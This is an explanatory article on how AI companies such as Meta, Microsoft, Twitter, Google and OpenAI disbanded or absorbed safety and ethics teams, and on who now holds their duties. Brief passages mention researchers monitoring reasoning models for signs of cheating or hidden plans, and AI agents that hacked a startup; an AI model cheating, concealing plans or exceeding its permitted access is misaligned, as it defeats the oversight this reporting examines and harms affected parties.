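# How AI companies have disbanded safety teams and moved their staff into product and research groups

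## Safety teams and what it means to disband one

A safety team at an AI company is a named group whose main job is to find, study or reduce harm from the company's AI systems. Large developers tend to have several such teams and to rearrange them often. Since 2022, Twitter, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) have each reportedly closed or broken up at least one. Some staff lost their jobs, and others moved into the groups that build models and products. Critics usually see these moves as a retreat from safety, while the companies tend to say that safety staff work better beside the engineers.

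To disband a team is to end it as a unit with its own name, head and remit, whether or not anyone loses a job. The company usually then absorbs the team, moving its people or duties into product, infrastructure or research groups. Companies also disband and absorb teams that don't work on safety. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* describes the company moving its robotics researchers under the chief research officer and its hardware staff to the product side. A reorganization therefore reveals very little unless one also knows what work the team did and who does it now.

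### Four kinds of team

Responsible AI teams deal mostly with harms a product can cause today, such as bias, loss of privacy and misuse. Much of their work is reviewing products before launch. For example, a product group that wants to launch a tool for ranking job applicants describes the tool, its training data and its likely users to the responsible AI team, which looks for what could go wrong and asks for tests or changes.

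A bias test on that tool would compare its error rates across groups of people. Suppose it wrongly rejects 3 of every 100 qualified men and 6 of every 100 qualified women. The overall accuracy may look excellent, and only the comparison shows that qualified women are twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. The team then has to find the cause, often in the training data, and persuade the product group to fix it.

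Other staff watch products after release. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety" teams that write the rules for using its models, monitor what users and models do, act against violations and pass what they learn to colleagues who work on earlier stages.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. The daily work resembles other machine-learning research, in which people train or probe models, measure the results and write them up. Some alignment researchers currently study the text a "reasoning" model produces as it works through a problem before answering. They can check that text for signs that the model is cheating or planning something it should not, as long as future models still produce text that people can follow. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal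 chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, three researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 had raised concerns inside the company about new designs that could make models harder to understand. Much alignment work is not tied to a launch date, so a company can cut it without delaying a product.

Teams that test for catastrophic risk have a narrower job, which is to find out whether a model could help someone kill thousands of people or do comparable damage by itself. The best-documented example is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which has worked under the company's published rules for measuring such risks and deciding what safeguards they need. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The three areas that get the closest attention are biological and chemical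 weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Bias in a hiring tool falls far below the threshold for severe harm, so a company with a catastrophic-risk team still needs someone else to look at bias.

In outline, staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, using the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the first idea to release of the agent. Every model within the rules' scope goes through automated tests first. If the results need checking, the company can order a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. Staff then judge whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. "High" means that it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" that it creates an unprecedented one. A High model needs adequate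 safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them while still in development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time. It said that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Advisory teams consider whether the company and society are ready for future AI. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on both, according to BizFocusHub's *Another safety team is disbanded by OpenAI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people do.) The company's Mission Alignment team had the even less defined task of promoting its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Such teams produce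 papers, briefings and internal argument. Because they have no test to run before each launch, it is hard for outsiders, and perhaps for the company, to tell what changes when a team is disbanded.

### Where the teams sit and who can stop a release

A safety team may be its own department, under an executive who reports to the chief executive. It may also sit within research, under the person responsible for making models more capable, or within a product group, under the person responsible for shipping. Safety staff in a research or product group are "embedded". Staff who report to someone not responsible for building or shipping the model have an independent reporting line.

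Meta's hiring of the security startup Virtue AI in June 2026 is an example of embedding. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, two of the three founders were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and the third to the head of Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab. A company can also split safety work between teams at different levels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, says Alibaba Cloud does some of this work in the team behind its Qwen models and some in the company's security team.

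A place on the chart is a different matter from the power to stop a release. Most safety teams advise. OpenAI has set out its own chain of decision in unusual detail, and it shows how far the testers stand from the final word:

1. Staff test the model and write a report on its capabilities. If the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, they write a second report on those.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reads the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.
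3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. He can reject the panel's advice or decide without it.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and, where necessary, the board can reverse it.

The company's leadership also appoints the panel's members to one-year terms. OpenAI states in its 2025 rules that the panel has no ability to "filibuster". The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the panel. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, can halt a release independently of the executives.

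There is some disagreement about how strong the last step is. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the board committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a model's release. The rules may also change soon. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was working on a new version of the framework.

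Under rules like these, a testing team has no veto, but disbanding it puts at risk the evidence that the people with the veto rely on. A stop can also come from outside an independent safety department. In August 2026 Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with some training runs until the runs met new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying this would last "as long as it takes". Her job covers both building models and making them safe. An executive in that position can stop work quickly, but has to weigh the stop against her own research schedule.

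### Five events behind one headline

"Company disbands safety team" can mean at least five different things. An invented example helps tell them apart. A company has a ten-person team called Model Risk, made up of a head, four people who test whether models can help with biological weapons, four who test whether they can help with hacking, and one who combines the results into a single report before each release.

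In the simplest case, the company lays off all ten. Outsiders find out quickly because the staff start looking for work, some of them write about the layoffs, and the company usually has to confirm the cut. But outsiders cannot see whether anyone has taken over the tests.

Now suppose that all ten move into the research department and keep running the same tests on the same schedule, under a new boss. The name Model Risk disappears from the company's pages, but the staff's job profiles may not change, because a research scientist can keep the same title. The best sign of continuity comes months later in the next system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. If the tests are all there and as thorough as before, the work has probably survived, though a different manager can now tell the testers to hurry up.

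The company could instead move the ten to other work, such as a coding assistant. On the day of the announcement, this looks exactly like the move into research, and a spokesperson can truthfully say that all ten still work there and care about safety. The lost safety work may result in a thinner system card, but outsiders may see no change at all if the company drops tests it never published.

Splitting the duties is harder to judge. The biology testers may move to a biology group and the hacking testers to the security department, while the head takes another post and nobody replaces the person who wrote the combined report. Every test continues. But if both groups now get three days for testing instead of ten, nobody is responsible for noticing the combined effect, or for asking whether a model that falls just short of two thresholds is worrying when both results are considered together.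 A spokesperson can still truthfully name a person responsible for each subject. A reporter can learn more by asking who is responsible for the overall assessment and whether that person has time for it.

In the last case, the head leaves, a deputy takes over, and the other nine stay where they are. This may be the smallest change, but it can draw the most attention because the head is often the only team member outsiders have heard of.

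Real reorganizations combine these five events. In August 2026, press accounts reported that the duties of OpenAI's Preparedness team were going to senior staff in several existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for each subject all reported to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts and notes that the division of duties by subject is undisputed. Much of the disagreement is about which of the five events should be called "disbanding".

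A team can also lose work without any reorganization. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, made the Preparedness team responsible for running safety drills. The team still existed in 2025, but OpenAI reported in the change log for that year's version that it had "deprioritized" the drills in favour of continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

### How the public finds out

AI companies rarely announce that they have closed a safety team. The news comes out through leaked memos, anonymous staff, spokespeople and job profiles, each of which is useful for establishing different facts.

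A leaked memo establishes dates, names, reporting lines and what managers told their staff, but it is poor evidence of what happened next. According to People Matters, the internal memo announcing the Virtue AI hires called keeping Meta's systems safe and trustworthy "foundational". About four months later, Meta let the founders and their team go. Its spokesperson attributed the split to different ways of working and said the lab was still committed to AI safety.

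Unnamed staff can report what a memo leaves out, such as whether the tests got shorter and whether anyone still reads the results. But the reader cannot check who they are, how much of the company they see, or whether they have a grievance. The risk of talking also affects who talks. Before OpenAI fired three researchers in 2026, it made them unlock their phones for its security team, which suspected them of leaking to an outside safety researcher. The company says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers deny mishandling anything, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they fear the firings have discouraged open disagreement inside the company. Whoever is right, colleagues who watched this will hesitate to talk to reporters. The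 Future of Life Institute found that Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticize the company. Silence from the staff of a disbanded team is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Spokespeople speak on the record, and a company suffers some harm if a flat statement turns out to be false. They are most useful on formal facts, such as who reports to whom. But they choose the words and can decline to give details. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints at length OpenAI's statement on the three dismissals. OpenAI said that its inquiry had found more than the researchers' letter disclosed. It did not say what, adding that it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot test the claim.

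Employees write their own public job profiles, which can reveal a change that the company never announced. The newsletter Obsolete learned from a LinkedIn post that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of Preparedness weeks earlier and become an intern at the same company. A profile gives a title and a rough date, but it doesn't show whether a "member of technical staff" is testing for bioweapons or improving a shopping feature.

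The first news of the Preparedness reorganization came from one report in the Financial Times, and most of the other coverage repeated it. Ten headlines may therefore rest on only that report and OpenAI's denial. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a summary written by a language model in the OECD's AI incident monitor, presents the dissolution as fact. It is dated two days before The Next Web added the company's denial to its own article. The coverage is also inconsistent about job losses. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* refers to "staff cuts", whereas The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

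The table below lists the main cases since 2022. It is biased because only companies that once built a safety team can disband one. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is not listed because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. OpenAI disputes that the Preparedness entry belongs in the table, and the entry for its safety organization refers to a merger with research.

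| Year | Company | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Twitter | Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability |
| 2023 | Microsoft | Ethics and Society |
| 2023 | Meta | Responsible AI |
| 2024 | Google | Responsible Innovation |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Superalignment |
| 2024 | OpenAI | AGI Readiness |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Mission Alignment |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Safety organization |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Preparedness |

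## Meta's Responsible AI team

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to the group that builds its generative AI products. Meta confirmed the main facts, so people mostly disagree about its reasons. It is also hard to say how much the company gave up, because the team had little formal power and Meta had already laid off some of its members.

### Origins and remit

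In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. (The company renamed itself Meta in 2021.) *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) reports that Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team to examine the effects of Facebook's algorithms on society. Quiñonero, who later headed Preparedness at OpenAI, knew those algorithms well because he had built some of the first ones for targeting users with content.

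The team began in April 2018 as the five-person Society and AI Lab. In 2020 it merged with a data privacy team and became Responsible AI. News reports often give 2019 as the starting year instead.

The team's remit was open at first. One early proposal was to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hide them by default. In late August 2018, Donald Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook, Twitter and Google of bias against conservatives. Three weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team began, and bias in AI became its top priority. The team then received more money and staff. Facebook was running thousands of models and had checked almost none of them for bias.

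Hao argues that this choice helped Facebook head off regulation that might slow its growth. It also left the team without a mandate to change the recommendation systems that spread misinformation and extreme content. She went through a list of Facebook's other projects with the company and found that no other team had such a mandate either. Facebook rejects her account of its motives, and a spokesperson told her that it built the team "because it was the right thing to do". Whatever the motive, the team Meta split in 2023 had never worked mainly on the harms Facebook was best known for.

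The team built tools for measuring bias. Kloumann and Tannen (2021), in *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, describe one called Fairness Flow, which compared how well a model performed for different groups of people and checked the labels that people attached to training data. For example, reviewers might wrongly mark harmless posts as abusive more often when the posts are in a particular dialect. A model trained on those labels would learn the mistake but still score well when tested against them. Checking the labels themselves can reveal the problem. Fairness Flow could not analyse every type of model, and people still had to decide whether a difference was unfair and what to do about it.

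By June 2021 the team's stated remit was much wider. Facebook (2021) listed five "pillars" of responsible AI, covering privacy, fairness, safety, transparency and accountability. Other groups did part of this work, and the company ran a separate privacy review for all its products. Responsible AI's own projects included a standard format for documenting models, a method for assessing an AI system's likely effects before launch, and Fairness Flow.

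### Advice without a veto

According to Hao, the team's early members planned to start by writing guidelines for the product teams. They hoped the team would later become a central office that evaluated AI projects across the company and stopped those that broke the guidelines.

Facebook's 2021 post suggests that the team was still far from that. Product teams could get "Fairness Consultations" with experts. The team had also developed a way to rate each product's progress on fairness, and product teams within the AI department were starting to include these ratings in their goals. For the rest of the company, Facebook said only that it aimed to "eventually require similar goals". It hoped the new impact assessments would complement its existing launch reviews. A manager in advertising could probably still decline the team's help.

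Former employees told Hao that they had struggled to get support or money for work that did not directly help Facebook grow, at least before Zuckerberg took an interest. Many of her sources spoke anonymously because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation, but the company's own post tends to support what they said about authority.

Facebook's leaders also disagreed about whether such work needed a central team. Hao asked why no team was responsible for how content ranking spreads misinformation. A spokesperson replied that Facebook doesn't work that way, and that specialists in each part of the platform handled the problem. But Schroepfer had earlier told Hao that he created Responsible AI because a dedicated team was "best practice" for an area that was important, urgent and poorly defined. As the area matures, he said, product teams take on more of the work, but the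 company still needs the central team to keep up with the latest research.

### Two changes in 2022

Schroepfer's successor, Andrew Bosworth, announced on 2 June 2022 that most of the central AI department would move into the product groups (Meta, 2022). Jerome Pesenti, the department's head, had drawn up the plan and would leave that month. Bosworth wrote that central control had helped in some areas but made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products. He argued that central teams run into trouble when the "last mile" between their work and the finished product is too long for the product teams to cover.

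The teams working on recommendations, advertising and user protection went to product engineering. Responsible AI went to the Social Impact group, which builds tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platforms, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. Bosworth did not explain this choice in his post. It seems strange, because the plan was meant to bring AI closer to the products, but it put the people who checked for bias in a different group from the advertising and recommendation models. Quiñonero had left in 2021, so within about a year the team had lost both its founder and the executive who ran its department.

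The work continued, and in a January 2023 progress report, Meta (2023) described new datasets, efforts to prevent bias in ad delivery, and ways to give users more control over what they see.

By then Meta had closed another team with a similar name, Responsible Innovation, which tried to foresee the harms of any new product, whether or not it used AI. Margaret Stewart, the vice president who helped to found it, explains in *Breadth & depth* (2021) that a product team would come to her group early in the design, perhaps for a "Foresight Workshop". Together they would work out who might misuse the product or suffer from it, looking at ten areas that ranged from safety to economic security. The group, which Stewart compared to a family doctor, would then bring in specialists on privacy, safety or AI. It advised Facebook Dating to leave out a filter for race, according to the gaming magazine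 PC Gamer.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the group. Taylor (2022) pointed out in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that Stewart had praised the group in public only a year earlier. GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team* gives the group's size as "dozens" of engineers, ethicists and others, while APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, which reposts a CNET report, gives it as around 20.

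Meta told the Journal that most of the staff would do similar work elsewhere in the company, although it did not guarantee them jobs. GamesIndustry.biz reports that Meta thought teams for specific issues would work better than one general team, but Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* says the spokesperson gave no reason. If GamesIndustry.biz is right, Meta's reason is hard to reconcile with Stewart's account of why the group existed. Meta already had teams for specific issues in 2021, and she had set up Responsible Innovation because nobody was looking at the whole product. All 20 or so people could have carried on as specialists without anyone doing that job.

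### The split of November 2023

The Responsible AI team had shrunk before Meta split it up. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* says Meta laid off some members earlier in 2023 and then restructured the rest. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* also mentions a series of shakeups within the team before the split.

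As late as 20 October, in a public submission on AI safety for the British government's summit, Meta (2023) wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". Meta credited the team with work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. It also described how employees, contractors and outside firms had tried to get its language model, Llama 2, to give dangerous answers, but it did not say which team ran those tests. Much of the safety work on generative AI may already have been happening outside the Responsible AI team.

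About four weeks later, Meta disbanded the team. The technology news site The Information first reported the change after seeing an internal post about it, and Meta confirmed it on 18 November. Most of the staff were to join the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to develop products. The others would go to AI infrastructure, which, according to Verdict, works on the systems and tools for developing and running AI products.

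A Meta spokesperson told Reuters (2023) by email that the company wanted to bring the staff closer to the development of its core products and technologies. The spokesperson added that Meta would keep investing in safe AI development and that the staff would continue to support "relevant cross-Meta efforts" in this area. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* attributes the same words to Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman. The Decoder also quotes him saying that the changes would help Meta "better scale to meet our future needs".

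News outlets described the team's breakup differently. Reuters wrote that Meta was "dispersing" the members, and the trade magazine Computing called it "semi-disbanding". Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) says "disbanded" and attributes the news to a Meta spokesperson. "Disbanded" seems fair, since the team no longer existed as a unit.

It is much less clear what the staff did next. Carvill's promise about "relevant" efforts would hold for someone who tested image generators for bias all week, but also for someone who spent four days improving the image generator and one day answering other teams' questions about fairness. Neither "most" nor "some" comes with a number, so outsiders can't work out how many people were still doing safety work even on the day of the announcement.

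### Closeness to products, or resources for generative AI

Meta's stated reason has some support. Bosworth had made the same argument in 2022, so the company did not invent it when it disbanded the team. If Responsible AI was still in Social Impact by then, it was also far from the people building chatbots. Computing called the move sensible and compared it to dealing with security early in a software project. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* was more hostile but said the reason made sense "to a degree". These opinions are about whether the plan could work and reveal little about Meta's motives.

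The other explanation, from The Information's report as summarized by Verdict, is that the split was part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI. The timing fits this explanation well. Meta began releasing generative tools for advertisers in October, and it showed new tools for making videos and editing images on 16 November, two days before it confirmed the split. It had also cut jobs on the Responsible AI team in the same year that it created the generative AI group.

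TechTarget asked several analysts about the split. Nikhil Lai of Forrester connected it to Meta's "year of efficiency", when the company was refocusing on its core products. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that the team might not have contributed enough to revenue, and that Meta might expect new laws to make compliance more pressing than advice from in-house ethicists. Both were reasoning from outside the company, and Meta did not respond to TechTarget's request for comment.

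Where the staff went is better evidence of Meta's reasons. Facebook's 2021 post describes using AI to rank posts and find hate speech, and the company also used AI to target ads. If Meta had only wanted the staff to be closer to products, it might have placed them with the teams for feeds, ads and content moderation, but most went to a single new product group. This favours the resources explanation, though not decisively, because infrastructure staff can build tools that every product uses, and a sensible manager might send safety staff wherever the risks are newest.

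Schroepfer's rule also makes it harder to see the split as the natural end of a central team that had done its job. His conditions for having a dedicated team were that the work be important, fast-moving and poorly defined, and generative AI met all three in late 2023.

Meta may have wanted more people on generative AI and also believed that safety staff would achieve more there. The best evidence of which reason mattered more would be what the team's former members were working on six months later and whether anyone still ran bias checks on the older products.

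### Who holds the duties now

Meta does not appear to have named a successor to the team. Most of the public evidence since Meta disbanded it concerns the company's reviews of new products for privacy and other risks. These reviews overlap with Responsible AI's old work on fairness, which Facebook's 2021 post lists among the standards that guide its privacy review.

Risk assessors outside the product team used to have to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. In May 2025, NPR reported on the system replacing these reviews (WYSU, 2025). A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and sets requirements. The product team then verifies for itself that it has met them. One former employee objected that "engineers are not privacy experts". Facebook had already said in 2021 that it planned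 to automate more of its privacy reviews over the next several years, so the split of Responsible AI did not cause this change.

Later in 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. According to an internal memo quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, automation had produced more accurate and reliable results, and Meta no longer needed as many roles in some areas. Based on press reports, the article says Meta appeared to be merging several privacy and regulatory teams into a Regulatory Compliance Program office, managed from London. If so, that office may be the closest thing Meta has to a central owner of these duties. But a compliance office mainly checks whether a product meets the company's legal obligations, and a model can work badly for one group without breaking any law.

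Meta has also kept reorganizing the groups that build its models. In May 2025, Meta split one large AI organization into smaller teams, including one called AGI Foundations, in the hope of developing products faster, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the company cut 600 AI jobs that October while still hiring for others. Staff who moved from Responsible AI to generative AI in 2023 and stayed at Meta may well have changed managers again.

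Meta hired the founders of Virtue AI for safety work in 2026 and has already let them go. It remains unclear which group, if any, is now responsible for checking Meta's models for bias across all its products.

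## Ethics and responsibility teams at Twitter, Microsoft and Google

Meta moved most of its Responsible AI staff to new posts in 2023. Twitter had dismissed almost all of its equivalent team a year earlier. Microsoft moved most of a team to other groups and laid off the few who remained. Google broke up the team that reviewed its AI projects but continued the reviews. The companies gave different explanations, and the most revealing one comes from a leaked recording of a Microsoft manager.

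### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team looked for unintended harm in the company's own algorithms. Its leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had run responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture until November 2020, when she left to found Parity AI, a startup meant to help companies audit their models. Two months later Twitter hired her team, according to Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021).

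The team found evidence of racial bias in the software that automatically cropped pictures, and Twitter stopped using it, as Gizmodo (2022) reports. Chowdhury also launched a "bias bounty", a contest in which outsiders looked for bias in an algorithm. Other staff studied which posts the algorithms spread most widely. There is better public evidence of what this team achieved than there is for Facebook's fairness consultations, because Twitter withdrew the cropping software.

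A company takes a risk when it publishes research like this about itself. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* suggests that Twitter could take this risk because it was much smaller than Google or Facebook, so its findings were less likely to cause a worldwide scandal. The team's survival depended heavily on who ran Twitter because, as the article notes, an executive or board member could easily have made a case against the work.

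Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. On 3 November, Twitter emailed its roughly 7,500 employees to warn them of layoffs. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members of the ethics team, including Chowdhury, who said they had lost their jobs. One of them, Kristian Lum, wrote that Twitter had laid off the "entire META team minus one". Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager, wrote that the team was gone.

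There is little reason to doubt the basic facts, because named people described their own dismissals. The size of the team is less certain, since Gizmodo gives no headcount and half a dozen is only a minimum. If Lum was right, at most one person stayed. There is no sign that Twitter moved anyone to a product group.

In its email, Twitter said the layoffs were meant to put the company "on a healthy path" and did not mention the ethics team. Musk was cutting costs everywhere, and the press reported that about half of all employees would lose their jobs. Somebody almost certainly chose to cut the ethics team as a unit, because if Twitter had picked half its staff at random, a team of ten would have had only about a 1 in 100 chance of losing nine or more.

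The reason for the layoffs is less clear. Gizmodo describes them as the removal of Twitter's "top internal critics". Chowdhury, introducing her essay *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter's Culture From the Inside* (2023), blames unchecked power in the technology industry. However, companies also cut whole teams that don't criticize anyone. VentureBeat reports that Meta laid off all 50 members of Probability, a research team working on machine-learning infrastructure, the following week. Musk may have wanted to get rid of critics, or he may just have thought that Twitter could do without auditing its algorithms.

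Twitter does not appear to have named a successor to the team. When Gizmodo asked whether the AI accountability work would continue, the company did not immediately reply. A single remaining employee could not have continued the audits at a similar scale. Twitter had also dismissed its entire human rights team, which investigated abuse of journalists, activists and dissidents on the platform and might otherwise have taken over a small part of the work. Michael Kleinman of Amnesty International USA (2022) said the organization was "incredibly concerned" about the loss of both teams, given Twitter's record of failing to deal with hateful and abusive speech.

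### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped the company's designers and engineers apply its AI principles, while a separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, people in product groups would read the office's principles and not know how they applied to their work. A former member of Ethics and Society said that the team's job was to show them, and to write rules where none existed. For example, the team designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause and discussed them during development.

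The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. By 2022 it was studying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft products, including Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In tests, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work.

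The team wrote a memo warning that this could hurt artists and damage Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in a handful of countries anyway. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft could have chosen a different fix. The team apparently had no authority to require the safeguards it recommended.

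The tool came out in October 2022, the same month Microsoft reorganized the team. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, met the staff to explain the change, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting heavy pressure on managers to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the organization.

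One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying the team had always worried about Microsoft's effects on society and that those effects were significant. He refused, because the pressures had not changed. But he told the staff the team was "evolving" and not going away. More of the effort would go into the product teams, and the central hub would hand over some of its abilities and responsibilities.

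Montgomery gave the familiar argument for embedding safety staff after saying that the company needed to move faster. The two reasons are compatible, since embedded staff may catch problems sooner, but breaking up a central team can also save time by removing people who might ask for a delay. It isn't clear from the recording which effect Montgomery expected. The recording is still unusually good evidence that speed was part of the decision, because companies tend to leave this motive out of their public statements.

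Microsoft also had a financial incentive to move quickly. When it relaunched its Bing search engine with AI, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue. Members of Ethics and Society said they generally tried to support product development, but the company's leaders lost interest in the team's long-term thinking as competition intensified.

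Microsoft's team had 30 members two years before the reorganization and about seven after it. Platformer reports that most members transferred elsewhere in the company but doesn't give the team's size just before the change, so the number who moved is unclear. Those who stayed said that it was hard to carry out their plans with so few people.

On 6 March 2023, about five months after promising that the team would survive, Montgomery told its remaining members in an online meeting that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The closure was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees across the company.

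Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, dates the closure to January. Platformer's date is more credible because Platformer gives the day and hour of the call. Information Age also reports Microsoft's statement that the team had fewer than ten members, which agrees with Platformer's estimate of seven. Microsoft's figure is accurate, but it makes the loss look small because the company had already moved most of the team elsewhere.

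Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, and Platformer counted three groups at the company that still worked on the risks of AI. Microsoft said, without giving figures, that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and in the office who were "accountable for ensuring we put our AI principles into practice". *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) takes this to mean that the product teams now had plenty of such people. But Microsoft's full sentence says that these people are accountable "along with all of us at Microsoft", so "accountable" doesn't single out people who work on ethics.

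The surviving office was also not an obvious replacement, since Ethics and Society existed partly because product groups struggled to apply the office's principles. One employee said the closure left a "foundational gap" in how Microsoft designed AI products as a whole. Former members who moved to product groups may have filled some of that gap, but Platformer did not report whether they did.

Information Age reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Twitter, like Microsoft, cut AI ethics staff in early 2023. It puts the number affected in the dozens, out of the tens of thousands of people whom large technology companies laid off. Ethics teams were small to begin with, so a company could lose all of its ethicists without noticeably changing the total.

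*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) appeared on the same day as an appeal for a moratorium to halt the industry's "out-of-control race". Musk joined in the appeal less than five months after Twitter dismissed its own ethics team.

### Google's Responsible Innovation team

Google published its AI Principles in 2018. They set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and originally listed four kinds of application Google would not pursue, including certain weapons and surveillance tools. The Responsible Innovation team applied these principles across the company. In 2022 Google expanded the team and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) presents the move as a "milestone" toward more centralized governance.

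Long before launch, product teams could attend office hours with experts or ask ProFair, a group within the central team, to test their AI products for bias and other weaknesses. They could then request a full review before launch, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*.

Reviewers judged a risk by how severe, likely and frequent the harm would be. A translation tool that gets someone's gender wrong does less damage per mistake than a tool that misreads a medical scan, but it may err far more often. Reviewers also considered the harm of not launching. A flawed diagnostic tool might still help patients who would otherwise see no specialist.

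The reviewers could approve a project, approve it with recommendations, or ask for a broader rework. Google does not list outright refusal as an outcome, and it says most reviews ended in approval if the product team took the reviewers' suggestions. A review could still change a product a great deal. When Google was developing Parti and Imagen, two models that generate images from text, reviewers worried about deepfakes, pornography and harmful stereotypes, so Google blocked the models from generating people, even in early internal tests.

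Employees who tried the models were disappointed, partly because similar tools from other companies could generate people. Researchers then produced 20,000 artificial images of faces and checked whether existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. The software worked well enough for Google to allow images of people without photorealistic faces. Google still decided not to release Imagen to the public that year. The model drew people less well than other subjects, tended to give them lighter skin and showed some professions in line with Western gender stereotypes.

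Google had become more permissive by the following year. *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes how the company weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation from photorealistic images of people against the benefits to small businesses. Google chose to make image generation available with strict testing and filters. Its safeguards may have improved, or it may have become more willing to accept the risk as its rivals released products. Google's two reports do not contain enough detail to distinguish between these explanations.

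The number of reviews also more than doubled in a year, according to Google, from "hundreds" in 2022 to more than 500 in 2023. If the 2023 total was only slightly above 500, the 2022 total was at most about 250. These figures are hard to reconcile with the "thousands" of reviews since 2019 that Google mentions in its post on responsible innovation. Google may have done many more in the early years, or counted smaller consultations as reviews.

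Google reports the number of these reviews but not the number of reviewers, so its figures don't show whether each project got as much attention in 2023 as before. By the end of 2022, 423 volunteers, up from 75 a year earlier, supported the central team by advising on the principles and helping to test products. They could spend up to a fifth of their working hours on this with their managers' approval.

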